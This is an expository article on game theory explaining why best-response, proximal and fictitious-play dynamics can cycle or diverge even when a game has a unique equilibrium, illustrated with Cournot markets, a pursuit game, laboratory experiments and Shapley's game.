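# Why best-response and proximal dynamics can fail to reach equilibrium, and which assumptions restore convergence

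## What are best-response and proximal dynamics, and what counts as convergence?

Best-response dynamics models how the players of a game might reach an equilibrium. Each player repeatedly switches to whatever is best for itself given what the others are currently doing. In proximal dynamics, each player weighs the gain from switching against a penalty for moving far from its last choice. Much of the appeal of both processes is that no one has to compute the equilibrium in advance. However, neither is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, even when the game has exactly one.

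### Games and equilibria

A game has $N$ players. Player $i$ picks a choice $x_i$ from a set $X_i$ and has a cost $f_i(x_i, x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ denotes the other players' choices. (Many economists maximise payoffs instead, which is equivalent after a change of sign.) A profile lists one choice for each player. Player $i$'s best response to a profile is the choice that minimises $f_i$ while the other players' choices stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player is playing a best response, so no player can lower their cost by changing only their own choice.

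Take a quantity game, in which $N$ firms each decide how much to produce. Firm $i$ picks $x_i \ge 0$ and its cost is

$$\tfrac12 x_i^2 + \Big(\tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} x_j - 1\Big)x_i .$$

Producing becomes less profitable as rivals produce more. Setting the derivative in $x_i$ to zero gives the best response: 1 minus half of the rivals' total, or 0 if that is negative. With two firms, each produces 2/3 in the only equilibrium, since $1 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac23$. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, study a family of such games in which a network determines who affects whom. Economists have used them to model research spending, vaccination and crime.

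In a finite game, each player chooses from a finite list of actions. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch. Players can instead use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof builds a map that shifts probability towards actions that do better than the player's current mixture, and shows that the map leaves a strategy profile unchanged exactly when the profile is an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem then implies that the map has a fixed point, but not that applying the map repeatedly leads there.

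That gap matters to anyone who uses equilibrium as a prediction. If ordinary adjustment would never bring people to an equilibrium, or would move them away from it after a small disturbance, an economist has little reason to expect to see it. Some economists use this test to choose among several equilibria. The gap also matters to engineers, for a more practical reason. In *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games*, Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues (2012) consider radio transmitters that share frequencies and interfere with one another, with no central controller to assign power levels. If each transmitter optimises against the interference it measures, the designer needs to know that the whole system will settle.

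### Who moves, and when

The rule "play a best response" doesn't specify when each player updates. Under simultaneous (Jacobi) updating, all players respond at once to the previous profile. Under sequential (Gauss-Seidel) updating, they take turns, each responding to the latest choices. If two firms in the quantity game start from zero and move simultaneously, each produces 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, alternating above and below 2/3 as they approach it. If they take turns, the first firm moves to 1 and the second to 0.5, then the first to 0.75 and the second to 0.625. The second firm therefore reaches 0.625 in two rounds, compared with four under simultaneous updating.

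Other timings turn up too. A random-order version picks one player at each step by lot, and Lei, Shanbhag and colleagues (2017), in *On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria*, also allow players to work from out-of-date information about their rivals. In continuous time, players drift instead of jumping:

$$\dot x = B(x) - x,$$

where $B(x)$ stacks everyone's best responses. Each player moves towards its current best response at a speed equal to the remaining gap. In a finite game a player may have several best responses at once, so the equation has to permit a set of possible velocities. Mathematicians call this a differential inclusion, and *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) uses one to analyse play in zero-sum games.

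### The proximal response

A player at $x_i$ who makes a proximal response picks the $z$ in $X_i$ that minimises

$$f_i(z, x_{-i}) + \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\|z - x_i\|^2 .$$

A small proximal step size $\tau$ penalizes movement heavily, while the proximal response approaches the plain best response as $\tau$ grows. Lei and colleagues, like Scutari and colleagues, use a constant that corresponds to $1/\tau$. In the quantity game, a firm with current quantity $x_i$ and best response $b$ moves to $(x_i + \tau b)/(1+\tau)$, a weighted average of the two. With $\tau = 1$, it moves halfway to $b$.

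One reason to study this rule is that changing course has a cost. *Alternating Proximal Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Convex Minimization Problems* (Attouch, Bolte and colleagues, 2008) compares the rule's penalty to friction in mechanics and to inertia in human decisions. Attouch's lectures, *Variational problems with weak coupling* (2007), start from an agent who moves only when the gain covers the cost of the change. If the agent acts alone, each step gains at least its own cost, and total gains cannot exceed the best attainable value minus the starting one. The costs of all the steps therefore add up to a finite sum and must shrink towards zero. If the agent is minimizing a convex function (one that curves upward or is straight, never downward) and the penalty is quadratic, classical theorems of Martinet and Rockafellar from the 1970s show that the agent ends at a minimum. The argument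 needs the agent's gains to come from one unchanging function. In a game, the rivals' moves change that function every round, so the bound on total gains no longer holds.

Algorithm designers use proximal responses for a different reason, which is that best responses can jump or fail to be unique. Suppose a player chooses $x$ between −1 and 1 to minimize the cost $xy$, where $y$ is the opponent's choice. The best response is −1 when $y$ is positive and +1 when $y$ is negative, and every choice is equally good when $y$ is 0. A small change in $y$ near 0 can therefore move the player from one end of the interval to the other. The proximal response from the current choice $x$ is $x - \tau y$, cut off at the ends of the interval. It is always unique, and a small change in $y$ moves it only a little. Lei and colleagues trace proximal best-response schemes for games to work by Facchinei and Pang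 in 2009. Such schemes are still used. In *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026), agents learn their equilibrium strategies by a version of this rule.

Scutari and colleagues use the same penalty in a joint proximal step. All players move together to the equilibrium of the game in which every player's cost includes the penalty, so each player's move is optimal against the others' new choices rather than their old ones. In the two-firm quantity game with $\tau = 1$, starting from zero, separate proximal responses take both firms to 0.5, while the joint step takes them to 0.4. Every joint step requires solving a game, though an easier one than the original.

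### Why the target is right even when the path goes wrong

A fixed point is a profile that the process leaves unchanged. The fixed points of best-response dynamics are Nash equilibria by definition. Proximal dynamics has the same fixed points if each player's cost is convex in its own choice and the choice sets are convex (*Distributed Variable Sample-Size Gradient-response and Best-response Schemes for Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Problems*, 2018, citing Facchinei and Pang).

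When costs are convex, a point is an equilibrium exactly when every player's proximal response is to stay put. At an equilibrium, staying put minimises both the player's cost and the penalty, so it minimises their sum. Conversely, suppose a player's proximal response is to stay. The penalty has zero slope at that point, so the player's own cost must have no downhill direction there, and for a convex function such a point is a global minimum. Scutari and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for the joint step in monotone games, a class that later conditions rely on.

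When costs are convex, a process with a quadratic penalty can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, so it can fail only by not settling. The quadratic penalty is flat at zero, so if a player can lower its cost by moving, a small enough move lowers the cost by more than the penalty. If a player with cost $z^2/2$ instead had to pay a fee equal to the distance it moved, it would stay at any point between −1 and 1, because moving would save less than the fee. *The Nash Equilibrium with Inertia in Population Games* (Gentile, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2019) studies fees of this kind for switching between actions, with ride-hailing drivers as its application. The resting points there include all the Nash equilibria but can also include other points.

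### Equilibrium as a single inequality

Convex, differentiable costs also allow one formula for the whole equilibrium. Take each player's gradient, meaning the slope of its own cost in its own choice, and stack these into one vector $F(x)$. This is the game gradient; some authors call it the pseudo-gradient or the game Jacobian. In the two-firm quantity game $F(x, y) = (x + y/2 - 1,\; y + x/2 - 1)$. A profile $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

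$$F(x^*) \cdot (x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every allowed profile } x .$$

In words, no allowed change in a player's own choice initially lowers that player's cost. This kind of condition is called a variational inequality. Adding up the players' first-order conditions for a convex minimum gives the inequality, and comparing $x^*$ with profiles that differ from it in only one player's choice recovers each player's condition. When the equilibrium is in the interior of the choice sets, the inequality reduces to $F(x^*) = 0$, which again gives 2/3 for each player in the quantity game.

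In general, $F$ is not the gradient of any function, though it looks like one, and this causes much of the trouble. Gradient descent on a single function cannot cycle, because the function's value keeps falling. When players each follow their own slope, so that $\dot x = -F(x)$, they may not be decreasing any common function. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) points out that their joint path can therefore circle forever. In a potential game, such a common function does exist.

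### Contraction and spectral radius

The simplest way to prove that a process converges is to show that it is a contraction, a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below 1. The distance to the fixed point then shrinks at least geometrically, so the process converges to it from any starting point.

For the two-firm quantity game, write $e_x$ and $e_y$ for the firms' distances from 2/3. As long as neither firm hits zero, one simultaneous round gives

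$$\begin{pmatrix} e_x' \\ e_y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e_x \\ e_y \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix (the factors by which it scales vectors that it maps to multiples of themselves) are 1/2 and −1/2. The spectral radius is their largest absolute value, here 1/2, and the error halves every round. A linear iteration converges from every start exactly when its spectral radius is below 1. Taking turns gives a spectral radius of 1/4, which is why it converged faster above.

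Even when the spectral radius is below 1, a single step can increase the ordinary distance to equilibrium. Suppose one player overreacts and the other barely reacts, so that $e_x' = 2e_y$ and $e_y' = 0.2e_x$. The eigenvalues are about ±0.63, so play converges. But an error of (0, 1) first becomes (2, 0), twice as large, and only then (0, 0.4). If we instead measure the first player's error in units of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16, every round multiplies the larger of the two errors by about 0.63. Lei and colleagues also choose the measure of distance to suit the game.

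### How play can end

The best outcome is convergence of play, where the profile itself approaches an equilibrium, either from every starting point or only from nearby ones. Parise and Ozdaglar call an equilibrium asymptotically stable when play that starts close enough returns to it. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) shows that play converges to stable equilibria in those games exponentially fast, but that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as neighbours' influence on one another nears the limit of stability.

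Play can diverge past such a limit. If the two firms react three times as strongly, with best response $1 - \tfrac32 y$, the spectral radius is 3/2. Both producing 0.4 is still an equilibrium, but if both start at 0.5 and move simultaneously, each firm's output goes to 0.25, 0.625, 0.0625 and 0.906, landing farther from 0.4 each time. If output could be negative, the swings would grow without limit.

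Because output cannot fall below zero, the swings instead turn into a cycle in which both firms produce nothing, then both produce 1, then nothing again. This game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one firm produces 1 and the other 0. At each step of the cycle, each firm best-responds to the other's last move, but their two outputs belong to different equilibria. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, proved that when two players have random payoffs that share a potential, and each has enough actions, simultaneous best responses typically fall quickly into this kind of cycle, of length two, between two equilibria. In their simulations with three or more players, play usually reached an equilibrium.

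Sometimes only the time averages of play converge. In matching pennies with simultaneous best responses, the matcher copies the opponent's last coin and the other player shows the opposite of the matcher's. Starting from two heads, play runs through four profiles and returns to two heads. Neither player settles, but each shows heads half the time, which is the equilibrium frequency. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves something similar for a widely used family of smoother learning rules. Under these rules, play in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability keeps returning close to where it began. A convergent average may be enough for computing the equilibrium, but it is little help to an engineer whose transmitters have to stop changing power.

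Play can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Convex costs rule this out for the processes above, but Mazumdar and colleagues construct games without convexity in which gradient play converges to points where at least one player could do better by moving. For example, let both choices lie between −1 and 1, with costs $-x^2/2 + 2xy$ for the first player and $y^2 - 2xy$ for the second. Near (0, 0), gradient play spirals inward, and so do simultaneous proximal responses with $\tau = 0.1$, whose error shrinks by about 2% per round. But (0, 0) is not an equilibrium, because when $y = 0$ the first player's cost is $-x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = 0$. The second player's reactions push the first back to this point, and a cautious player who considers only nearby choices stays there.

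## How can best responses cycle or diverge when the equilibrium is unique?

In the two-firm market with tripled reactions, play cycled between pieces of two lopsided equilibria. But best responses can fail just as badly when the game has a single equilibrium and every player always has exactly one best response. The easiest way to see this is to add firms to the original quantity game.

### Too many firms in one market

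The quantity game is a simple case of Cournot's 1838 market model, in which each firm responds to the others' previous output. Suppose $N$ firms sell the same good at a price of 2 minus their total output, and production is free. Each firm's profit is then −2 times its cost in the quantity game, so its best response is the same in both games.

There is only one equilibrium, whatever the number of firms. Let $Q$ be total output in equilibrium. An active firm has $x_i = 1 - \tfrac12(Q - x_i)$, so $x_i = 2 - Q$, and $Q$ must be below 2. An idle firm would start producing unless $Q$ is at least 2. Active and idle firms therefore can't coexist, and the firms can't all be idle, because then $Q$ would be 0. So every firm produces $2 - Q = 2/(N+1)$, which is 0.4 with four firms.

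Now let all the firms respond at once. Write $e_i$ for firm $i$'s distance from its equilibrium output. As long as no firm hits zero, the next round's errors are

$$e_i' = -\tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} e_j .$$

If the errors sum to zero, the errors of firm $i$'s rivals add up to $-e_i$, so $e_i' = \tfrac12 e_i$ and each firm's error halves every round. If instead every firm is off by the same amount $e$, each one faces $N-1$ rivals with that error and moves to $-\tfrac{N-1}{2}\,e$. Any set of errors is a sum of these two types, so the eigenvalues are $1/2$, repeated $N-1$ times, and $-(N-1)/2$. Whether the process converges therefore depends on the error the firms share.

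Two firms converge, as before. With three, the shared error changes sign each round but keeps its size. If the equilibrium is 0.5 each and all three firms produce 0.4, they move to 0.6, then back to 0.4, and so on forever. With four or more firms, the error grows. Economists usually credit this result to Theocharis (1960), but Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, points out that Palander had made the same argument in 1939.

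Parise and Ozdaglar use the four-firm game as a counterexample. If every firm starts at zero, each one's best response is to produce 1. Each then faces rivals producing 3 in total, so its best response is to produce nothing. Play alternates between 0 and 1 and never gets near the equilibrium of 0.4. Even if all four firms start at 0.41, their distance from equilibrium grows by half each round, and by the eleventh round they are in the same cycle. Every firm is worse off in the cycle, where its cost alternates between 0 and 1, than at equilibrium, where its cost would be −0.08 every round.

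If the four firms take turns instead, play converges because each turn lowers a function they all share. Starting from zero, their outputs are about 0.41, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.34 after three turns each.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, prove that in a Cournot market with a linear price, constant unit costs that may differ between firms, and no negative output, simultaneous best responses always converge either to the equilibrium or to a cycle of length two. The proof relies on the fact that best responses reverse order, meaning that if every firm produces at least as much in one profile as in another, each firm's best response to the first is at most its best response to the second. Liu and colleagues first show that play must approach some cycle, and that this cycle contains a profile that is lowest for every firm. The response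 to the lowest profile is the highest one in the cycle, and the response to the highest is the lowest again, so the cycle closes after two steps.

They also list three forms a cycle can take. All firms may shut down in alternate rounds, as in the four-firm game. One or two firms may stay active throughout while the others produce only every second round. In the third form, exactly three firms are active, and their outputs rise and fall together by the same amount.

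Puu objects to the economics behind the result. A firm with constant unit cost could serve a market of any size, so adding such firms adds competitors that could each grow very large. Economists who ask whether competition is stable want to compare a few large firms with many small ones. Puu gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, which removes the instability. Making the firms' own costs curve more steeply has a similar effect in the quantity game. Replacing $\tfrac12 x_i^2$ with $\tfrac{\kappa}{2} x_i^2$ multiplies the shared error by $-(N-1)/(2\kappa)$ at each step, so four firms converge once $\kappa$ is above 1.5. The objection limits which real markets the example describes, but a unique equilibrium still does not guarantee convergence.

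### One changed coefficient

Taking turns made the four-firm game converge, but Parise and Ozdaglar show that it doesn't always work. They change only firm 1's coefficient on its rivals' output, from 1/2 to −3/2. Firm 1's best response becomes 1 plus 1.5 times the others' total output, so it now expands when they expand. The other three still cut back when any other firm produces more.

The game still has only one equilibrium, in which firm 1 produces 26/17 (about 1.53) and the others 2/17 (about 0.12). Uniqueness is guaranteed here because the game is strongly monotone, meaning that $(F(x)-F(y))\cdot(x-y)$ is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between $x$ and $y$. The multiple is 1/2, as in the original four-firm game.

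Starting from zero and taking turns, the firms produce 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the first round. Firm 1 then responds to its rivals' total of 0.875 by producing 2.3125, which drives all three of them to zero. With its rivals producing nothing, firm 1 goes back to 1, the others return to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the two rounds repeat forever. Starting near the equilibrium does not lead to convergence either, since one eigenvalue of a full round of turns is about −1.38.

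If all four firms start at zero output and respond at once, they end up in a three-step cycle. Firm 1 produces 1 while its rivals produce nothing, then 1 while they produce 0.5 each, then 3.25 while they produce nothing. This doesn't contradict the result of Liu and colleagues, because in the markets they study, every firm produces less when its rivals produce more.

### A pursuit game

The same trouble appears in a game with two players and no limits on their choices. One player chooses $x$ and the other $y$, with costs

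$$\frac{\mu}{2}x^2 + xy \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mu}{2}y^2 - xy,$$

where $\mu > 0$. The first player wants $x$ to have the opposite sign to $y$, and the second wants $y$ to have the same sign as $x$, so the second player pursues and the first evades. The term with $\mu$ makes large choices expensive. The best responses are $x = -y/\mu$ and $y = x/\mu$. Substituting one into the other gives $x = -x/\mu^2$, which only $x = 0$ satisfies, so $(0,0)$ is the unique equilibrium for every positive $\mu$. The game is strongly monotone with constant $\mu$, since the two $xy$ terms cancel when the players' gradients are combined.

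When both players respond simultaneously, $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y/\mu,\; x/\mu)$. Each step rotates play a quarter turn around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by $1/\mu$. Play spirals inward if $\mu$ is above 1, cycles through four points if $\mu$ equals 1, and spirals outward if $\mu$ is below 1.

If the players take turns, the first moves to $-y/\mu$ and the second then moves to $-y/\mu^2$. Each round multiplies the error by $-1/\mu^2$, so when $\mu$ is below 1 the error grows faster than under simultaneous play. The table shows both versions for $\mu = 1/2$.

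| Round | Both respond at once: (x, y) | Taking turns, x first: (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 1 | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.2, −0.4) |
| 2 | (−0.4, −0.4) | (0.8, 1.6) |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.8) | (−3.2, −6.4) |

Bounding the choices stops the growth but doesn't return play to the equilibrium. If $x$ and $y$ must lie between −1 and 1, simultaneous play from (0.1, 0.1) reaches the corner (1, 1) in four rounds and then cycles through the four corners, much as play in matching pennies cycles through its four profiles. Restricting the choices to whole numbers doesn't restore convergence either. *Best-response Algorithms for Lattice Convex-Quadratic Simultaneous Games* (Sankaranarayanan, 2024) shows that in games with quadratic costs and unbounded integer choices, best responses diverge from all but a finite number of starting points when every measure of how strongly one player's choice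 moves another's is above 1. In the pursuit game that measure is $1/\mu$.

The pursuit game is also a minimax problem, in which one player minimises and the other maximises the same function, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2 + xy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2$. *Improved Algorithms for Convex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2020) proves that alternating best responses converge for such problems if the interaction between the players is at most half as strong as the function's curvature in each player's own variable. In this game the condition is $\mu \ge 2$, which is stricter than necessary because play converges for every $\mu > 1$.

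Pursuit can also arise in an ordinary market with two firms. Suppose the price is 1 divided by total output, as it is when consumers spend a fixed amount on the good, and the firms' unit costs are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The best responses are then $x_1 = \sqrt{x_2/\alpha_1} - x_2$ and $x_2 = \sqrt{x_1/\alpha_2} - x_1$, and *Learning in Markets* (2021) shows that they can be unstable. Their slopes at the equilibrium, $(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)/(2\alpha_1)$ and $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)/(2\alpha_2)$, have opposite signs, so the lower-cost firm expands when its rival expands, while the higher-cost firm cuts output when its rival expands. When one firm's unit cost is more than $3 + 2\sqrt2$ (about 5.8) times the other's, the product of the slopes is below −1 and play moves away from the equilibrium.

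### A large investor and a small one

Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky (2026), in *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, give a recent example that looks harmless. Players divide fixed budgets among projects. Project $i$ pays out a total return governed by $a_i$, and a player who invests $x_i$ in it receives

$$\frac{a_i x_i}{b_i + \text{everyone's investment in project } i},$$

where $b_i$ is money already in the project. Each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own choice, so its best response is unique. The game also satisfies a condition due to Rosen that guarantees a unique equilibrium.

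Take two projects with $a = (9, 4)$ and $b = (2, 1)$, one player with a budget of 70 and another with a budget of 1. Suppose the small player puts everything into project 2. Let $s$ be the amount that the large player puts into project 1, which leaves $70 - s$ for project 2. At a best response, an extra unit of money must be worth the same to the large player in both projects. The marginal return from a project is $a_i$ times the money in it that belongs to others, divided by the square of all the money in it. The outside money is 2 in project 1, and in project 2 it is 1 from the baseline plus 1 from the small player. The condition is therefore

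$$\frac{9 \cdot 2}{(2+s)^2} = \frac{4 \cdot 2}{(72-s)^2}.$$

Dividing both sides by 2 and taking square roots gives $3/(2+s) = 2/(72-s)$, so $216 - 3s = 4 + 2s$ and $s = 212/5 = 42.4$.

If the small player puts everything into project 1 instead, the outside money is 3 there and 1 in project 2. The same calculation gives $27/(3+s)^2 = 4/(71-s)^2$, so $s$ is about 50.43.

When the large player has 42.4 in project 1, the small player puts its whole budget there, because its marginal return on the last unit is about 0.194, compared with 0.140 for the first unit in project 2. The large player then moves up to 50.43. The small player responds by moving everything to project 2, where its marginal return on the last unit is about 0.177, compared with 0.172 for the first unit in project 1. The large player goes back to 42.4, and if the players keep taking turns and responding exactly, this two-round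 cycle repeats forever. At the equilibrium, which lies between the two points, the large player puts about 48.4 into project 1 and the small player puts in about 0.76.

The small player has only 1/71 of the money, yet it can make the large player shift 8 units. The large player holds nearly all of each project, so most of what it gains by investing more in one comes at the expense of the money it has already invested there. There is so little outside money that a small change in it greatly affects the large player's choice. When the small player moves its single unit from project 2 to project 1, outside money rises from 2 to 3 in project 1 and falls from 2 to 1 in project 2.

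Turn-taking doesn't help, because the large player follows the small player's money while the small player avoids the large player's. Near the equilibrium, the large player's response shifts by about 8.2 for each unit the small player moves, and the small player's response shifts by about −0.49 for each unit the large player moves. A full round therefore multiplies a small error by about −4, as in the pursuit game with $\mu = 1/2$.

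Sonin and colleagues found numerically that every starting point except the equilibrium leads to the cycle. They report that best responses often converge quickly for other parameter values, but leave open which values produce which behaviour.

### Why one equilibrium is not enough

In each of these games, a player best responds to the others' current actions but ignores how they are about to change, so the adjustment is larger than the error it was meant to correct. Four firms in an empty market each produce as much as a single large producer would, and together they produce too much. In the pursuit and investment games, the first mover's choice is a best response only until the other player reacts to it.

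A graph in one variable shows why a unique equilibrium doesn't prevent cycling or divergence. Suppose a full round of play takes $x$ to $h(x)$, where $h$ is continuous and maps some interval to itself. For the four-firm game with identical outputs, $h(x) = \max(0, 1 - \tfrac32 x)$. With two players taking turns, $h(x)$ is one player's best response to the other's best response to $x$. An equilibrium is a point where the graph of $h$ meets the diagonal line $y = x$.

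When the equilibrium is unique, $h$ can't have a slope above 1 there. If it did, its graph would be above the diagonal just to the right of the equilibrium. The graph can't be above the diagonal at the right end of the interval, so it would have to meet the diagonal again, creating a second equilibrium. But the slope can be below −1, because the graph can cut steeply downward through the diagonal and never meet it again. Near the equilibrium, play then jumps from one side to the other, landing farther away each time.

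The four-firm game has slope −1.5, the investment game about −4, and the pursuit game, when the players take turns, $-1/\mu^2$.

When two players take turns, the slope is the product of their reactions to each other. If both cut back when the other expands, or both expand, the slope is positive, and it cannot exceed 1 if the equilibrium is unique. Tripling the reactions in the two-firm market raised the slope to 9/4, which is why that market also had lopsided equilibria. If one player expands when the other does, but the other cuts back when the first expands, the slope is negative, and the equilibrium can be unique however strong the reactions are.

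### What people do in a four-firm market

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) tested the four-firm prediction in *Stability of the Cournot Process* with 48 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each ran one of four firms in a market for 40 rounds, choosing an output between 0 and 100 each round. The price was 100 minus total output, with a minimum of 0, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium each firm produces 19.8, for a total of 79.2. If everyone had played exact best responses, total output would eventually have swung between 0 and 198.

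The experiment was designed to favor that prediction. After each round, players learned the total output of the other three firms. An on-screen calculator showed the most profitable response to any total they entered, and they used it in about two-thirds of rounds.

Six groups of four played each of two versions. In version A, everyone could change output every round. In version B, each player had a one-in-three chance each round of being stuck with the previous quantity. Huck and colleagues had shown earlier that such inertia makes best responses converge. When some players have to stay put, the others sometimes move alone, as in turn-taking. Best responses should multiply an error in total output by −3/2 each round in version A and by −2/3 on average in version B.

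Total output did not diverge in either version. Over the last 20 rounds, it averaged 84.0 in version A and 82.6 in version B, both slightly above the equilibrium of 79.2 and not significantly different from each other. In both versions, total output varied less in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The most common individual choice was in the range that contains 19.8.

So the inertia that the experimenters imposed can't be the reason for the stability, because version A was just as stable without it. Best responses with inertia don't describe version B very well either. They should make high totals tend to follow low ones, with a correlation of about −0.67 between successive totals, but the correlation in the data was +0.39.

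People rarely made full best responses even when they were free to, and this seems to matter because moving only part of the way can make this market stable. In version A, only about 5% of decisions went exactly to the best response. In 52% of cases, players either stayed where they were or moved less than 80% of the way towards it. If every firm closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap to its best response, each round multiplies the error in total output by $1 - \tfrac52\lambda$, so play converges whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.8.

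Partial adjustment can't fully explain the results, though, because players in version A moved away from their best response in about a fifth of their decisions. Huck and colleagues found that a mix of two rules fits better, with players partly best-responding and partly copying the average output of the other firms. They estimated a weight of about 0.57 on best responses for version A, and the mixture converges as long as that weight is below 0.8. They present this explanation as tentative because it rests on one experiment.

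*On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) models a market where some firms respond to last round's output and others play the equilibrium or predict their rivals correctly. It recovers Theocharis's three-firm threshold as a special case. In the quantity game, if only $k$ of the firms best-respond and the rest always produce the equilibrium amount, the shared error is multiplied by $-(k-1)/2$ each round, so only the best-responders count towards the threshold.

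Huck and colleagues describe a two-firm experiment by Cox and Walker (1998) in which the theory did predict behaviour. Play converged to an equilibrium that was stable under best responses and almost never came near an unstable one. But if each firm cut output when the other expanded, as in a linear Cournot market, the unstable equilibrium could not have been the only one, so play could converge to another.

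Rassenti et al. (2000), in *Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games*, ran markets with five sellers and a unique equilibrium. According to Huck and colleagues, the sellers had quite different costs, and their total output converged while their individual outputs did not. Under simultaneous best responses, the reverse should happen, with the gaps between firms' outputs settling quickly and total output swinging more and more widely.

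## Why do players in finite games cycle, even when they respond to the whole history of play?

In the market and pursuit games, each player responded only to the others' latest choices. Responding to the whole history might make play steadier, because a single round would then have less influence. Around 1950, George Brown proposed such a rule, called fictitious play. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as a mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. Brown wanted a way to solve zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Economists later used the rule as a model of how people learn.

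### How averaging repairs matching pennies

When both players of matching pennies respond to each other's last coin, play repeats the same four profiles every four rounds. Suppose instead that they use fictitious play, both start with heads, and a player who is indifferent repeats its last coin. They both show heads for one round. Then the matcher shows heads and the other player tails for two rounds, both show tails for four, and the matcher shows tails and the other heads for six. They then both show heads again for eight rounds.

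Play still cycles through the same four profiles, but each run of one profile lasts two rounds longer than the run before. The other player switches sides of the coin when the matcher's past surplus of heads over tails changes sign. The matcher then plays the same side for one more run, which builds up a new surplus. After that the matcher switches too, and the next run cancels the surplus and reverses its sign.

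Each run is longer than the last by a fixed amount, so the latest run becomes a smaller and smaller share of the history. After 10,000 rounds, each player's share of heads is within about one percentage point of one half, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. The frequencies converge to the equilibrium, but play doesn't. By round 10,000, each run lasts about 200 rounds, and one player loses every round of it.

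### Where the frequencies converge

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the frequencies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Miyasawa extended this in 1961 to all two-player games with two actions each, zero-sum or not. He needed a particular rule for breaking ties, because without one fictitious play fails to converge in some exceptional games with tied payoffs.

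Berger (2003) proved in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* that play still converges if one player has two actions, the other has any number $n$, and neither has tied payoffs. He draws the history of play as a path in a rectangle. The horizontal position is the share of time the two-action player has used its first action, and the vertical position is how much better that action currently does than the other. The path moves right in the upper part of the rectangle and left in the lower part, so if it never settles, it must keep circling clockwise. It also can't cross itself, because the position in the rectangle determines where both players go next. A path that circles forever without crossing itself has to approach a closed polygon, and Berger uses similar triangles to show that no such polygon exists. His proof is for continuous time, and he says the version with separate rounds follows by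 longer but routine calculations.

Convergence can be very slow. In a zero-sum game, the error can be measured as the total that the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's frequencies. Robinson's argument implies that when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, this error shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. If both players have ten actions, halving that bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is always $t^{-1/2}$, as in matching pennies, so four times as many rounds would halve the error.

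Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) disproved the conjecture when ties may be broken in any way. In their game, the column player pays the row player 1 if both choose the same action and nothing otherwise. With $n$ actions the error can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$, so with ten actions halving it can take about 1,000 times as many rounds. Their construction leaves one action unused for long stretches while the players work through a slow history of the same game with one action fewer, and the error of the smaller game adds to that of the larger one. The slow rate depends on breaking ties unfavourably. The counterexample doesn't cover a weaker form of the conjecture, in which players break ties at random or in a fixed order, and in the paper's preliminary simulations random tie-breaking gave roughly Karlin's rate.

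### Shapley's game

When players have three actions each and their interests are only partly opposed, the frequencies may never converge. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives the following example. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

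The row player wants to match the column player. The column player wants to be one step behind, with 3 counting as one step behind 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

Suppose both players start with action 1 and repeat their last action when indifferent. The column player moves to 3, the row player eventually follows, and the column player then moves to 2. Play cycles through the profiles 11, 13, 33, 32, 22 and 21, where the first digit is the row player's action.

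| Profile | First lap | Second lap |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | round 1 (1 round) | rounds 46–74 (29) |
| 13 | rounds 2–3 (2) | rounds 75–118 (44) |
| 33 | rounds 4–7 (4) | rounds 119–184 (66) |
| 32 | rounds 8–14 (7) | rounds 185–282 (98) |
| 22 | rounds 15–26 (12) | rounds 283–427 (145) |
| 21 | rounds 27–45 (19) | rounds 428–641 (214) |

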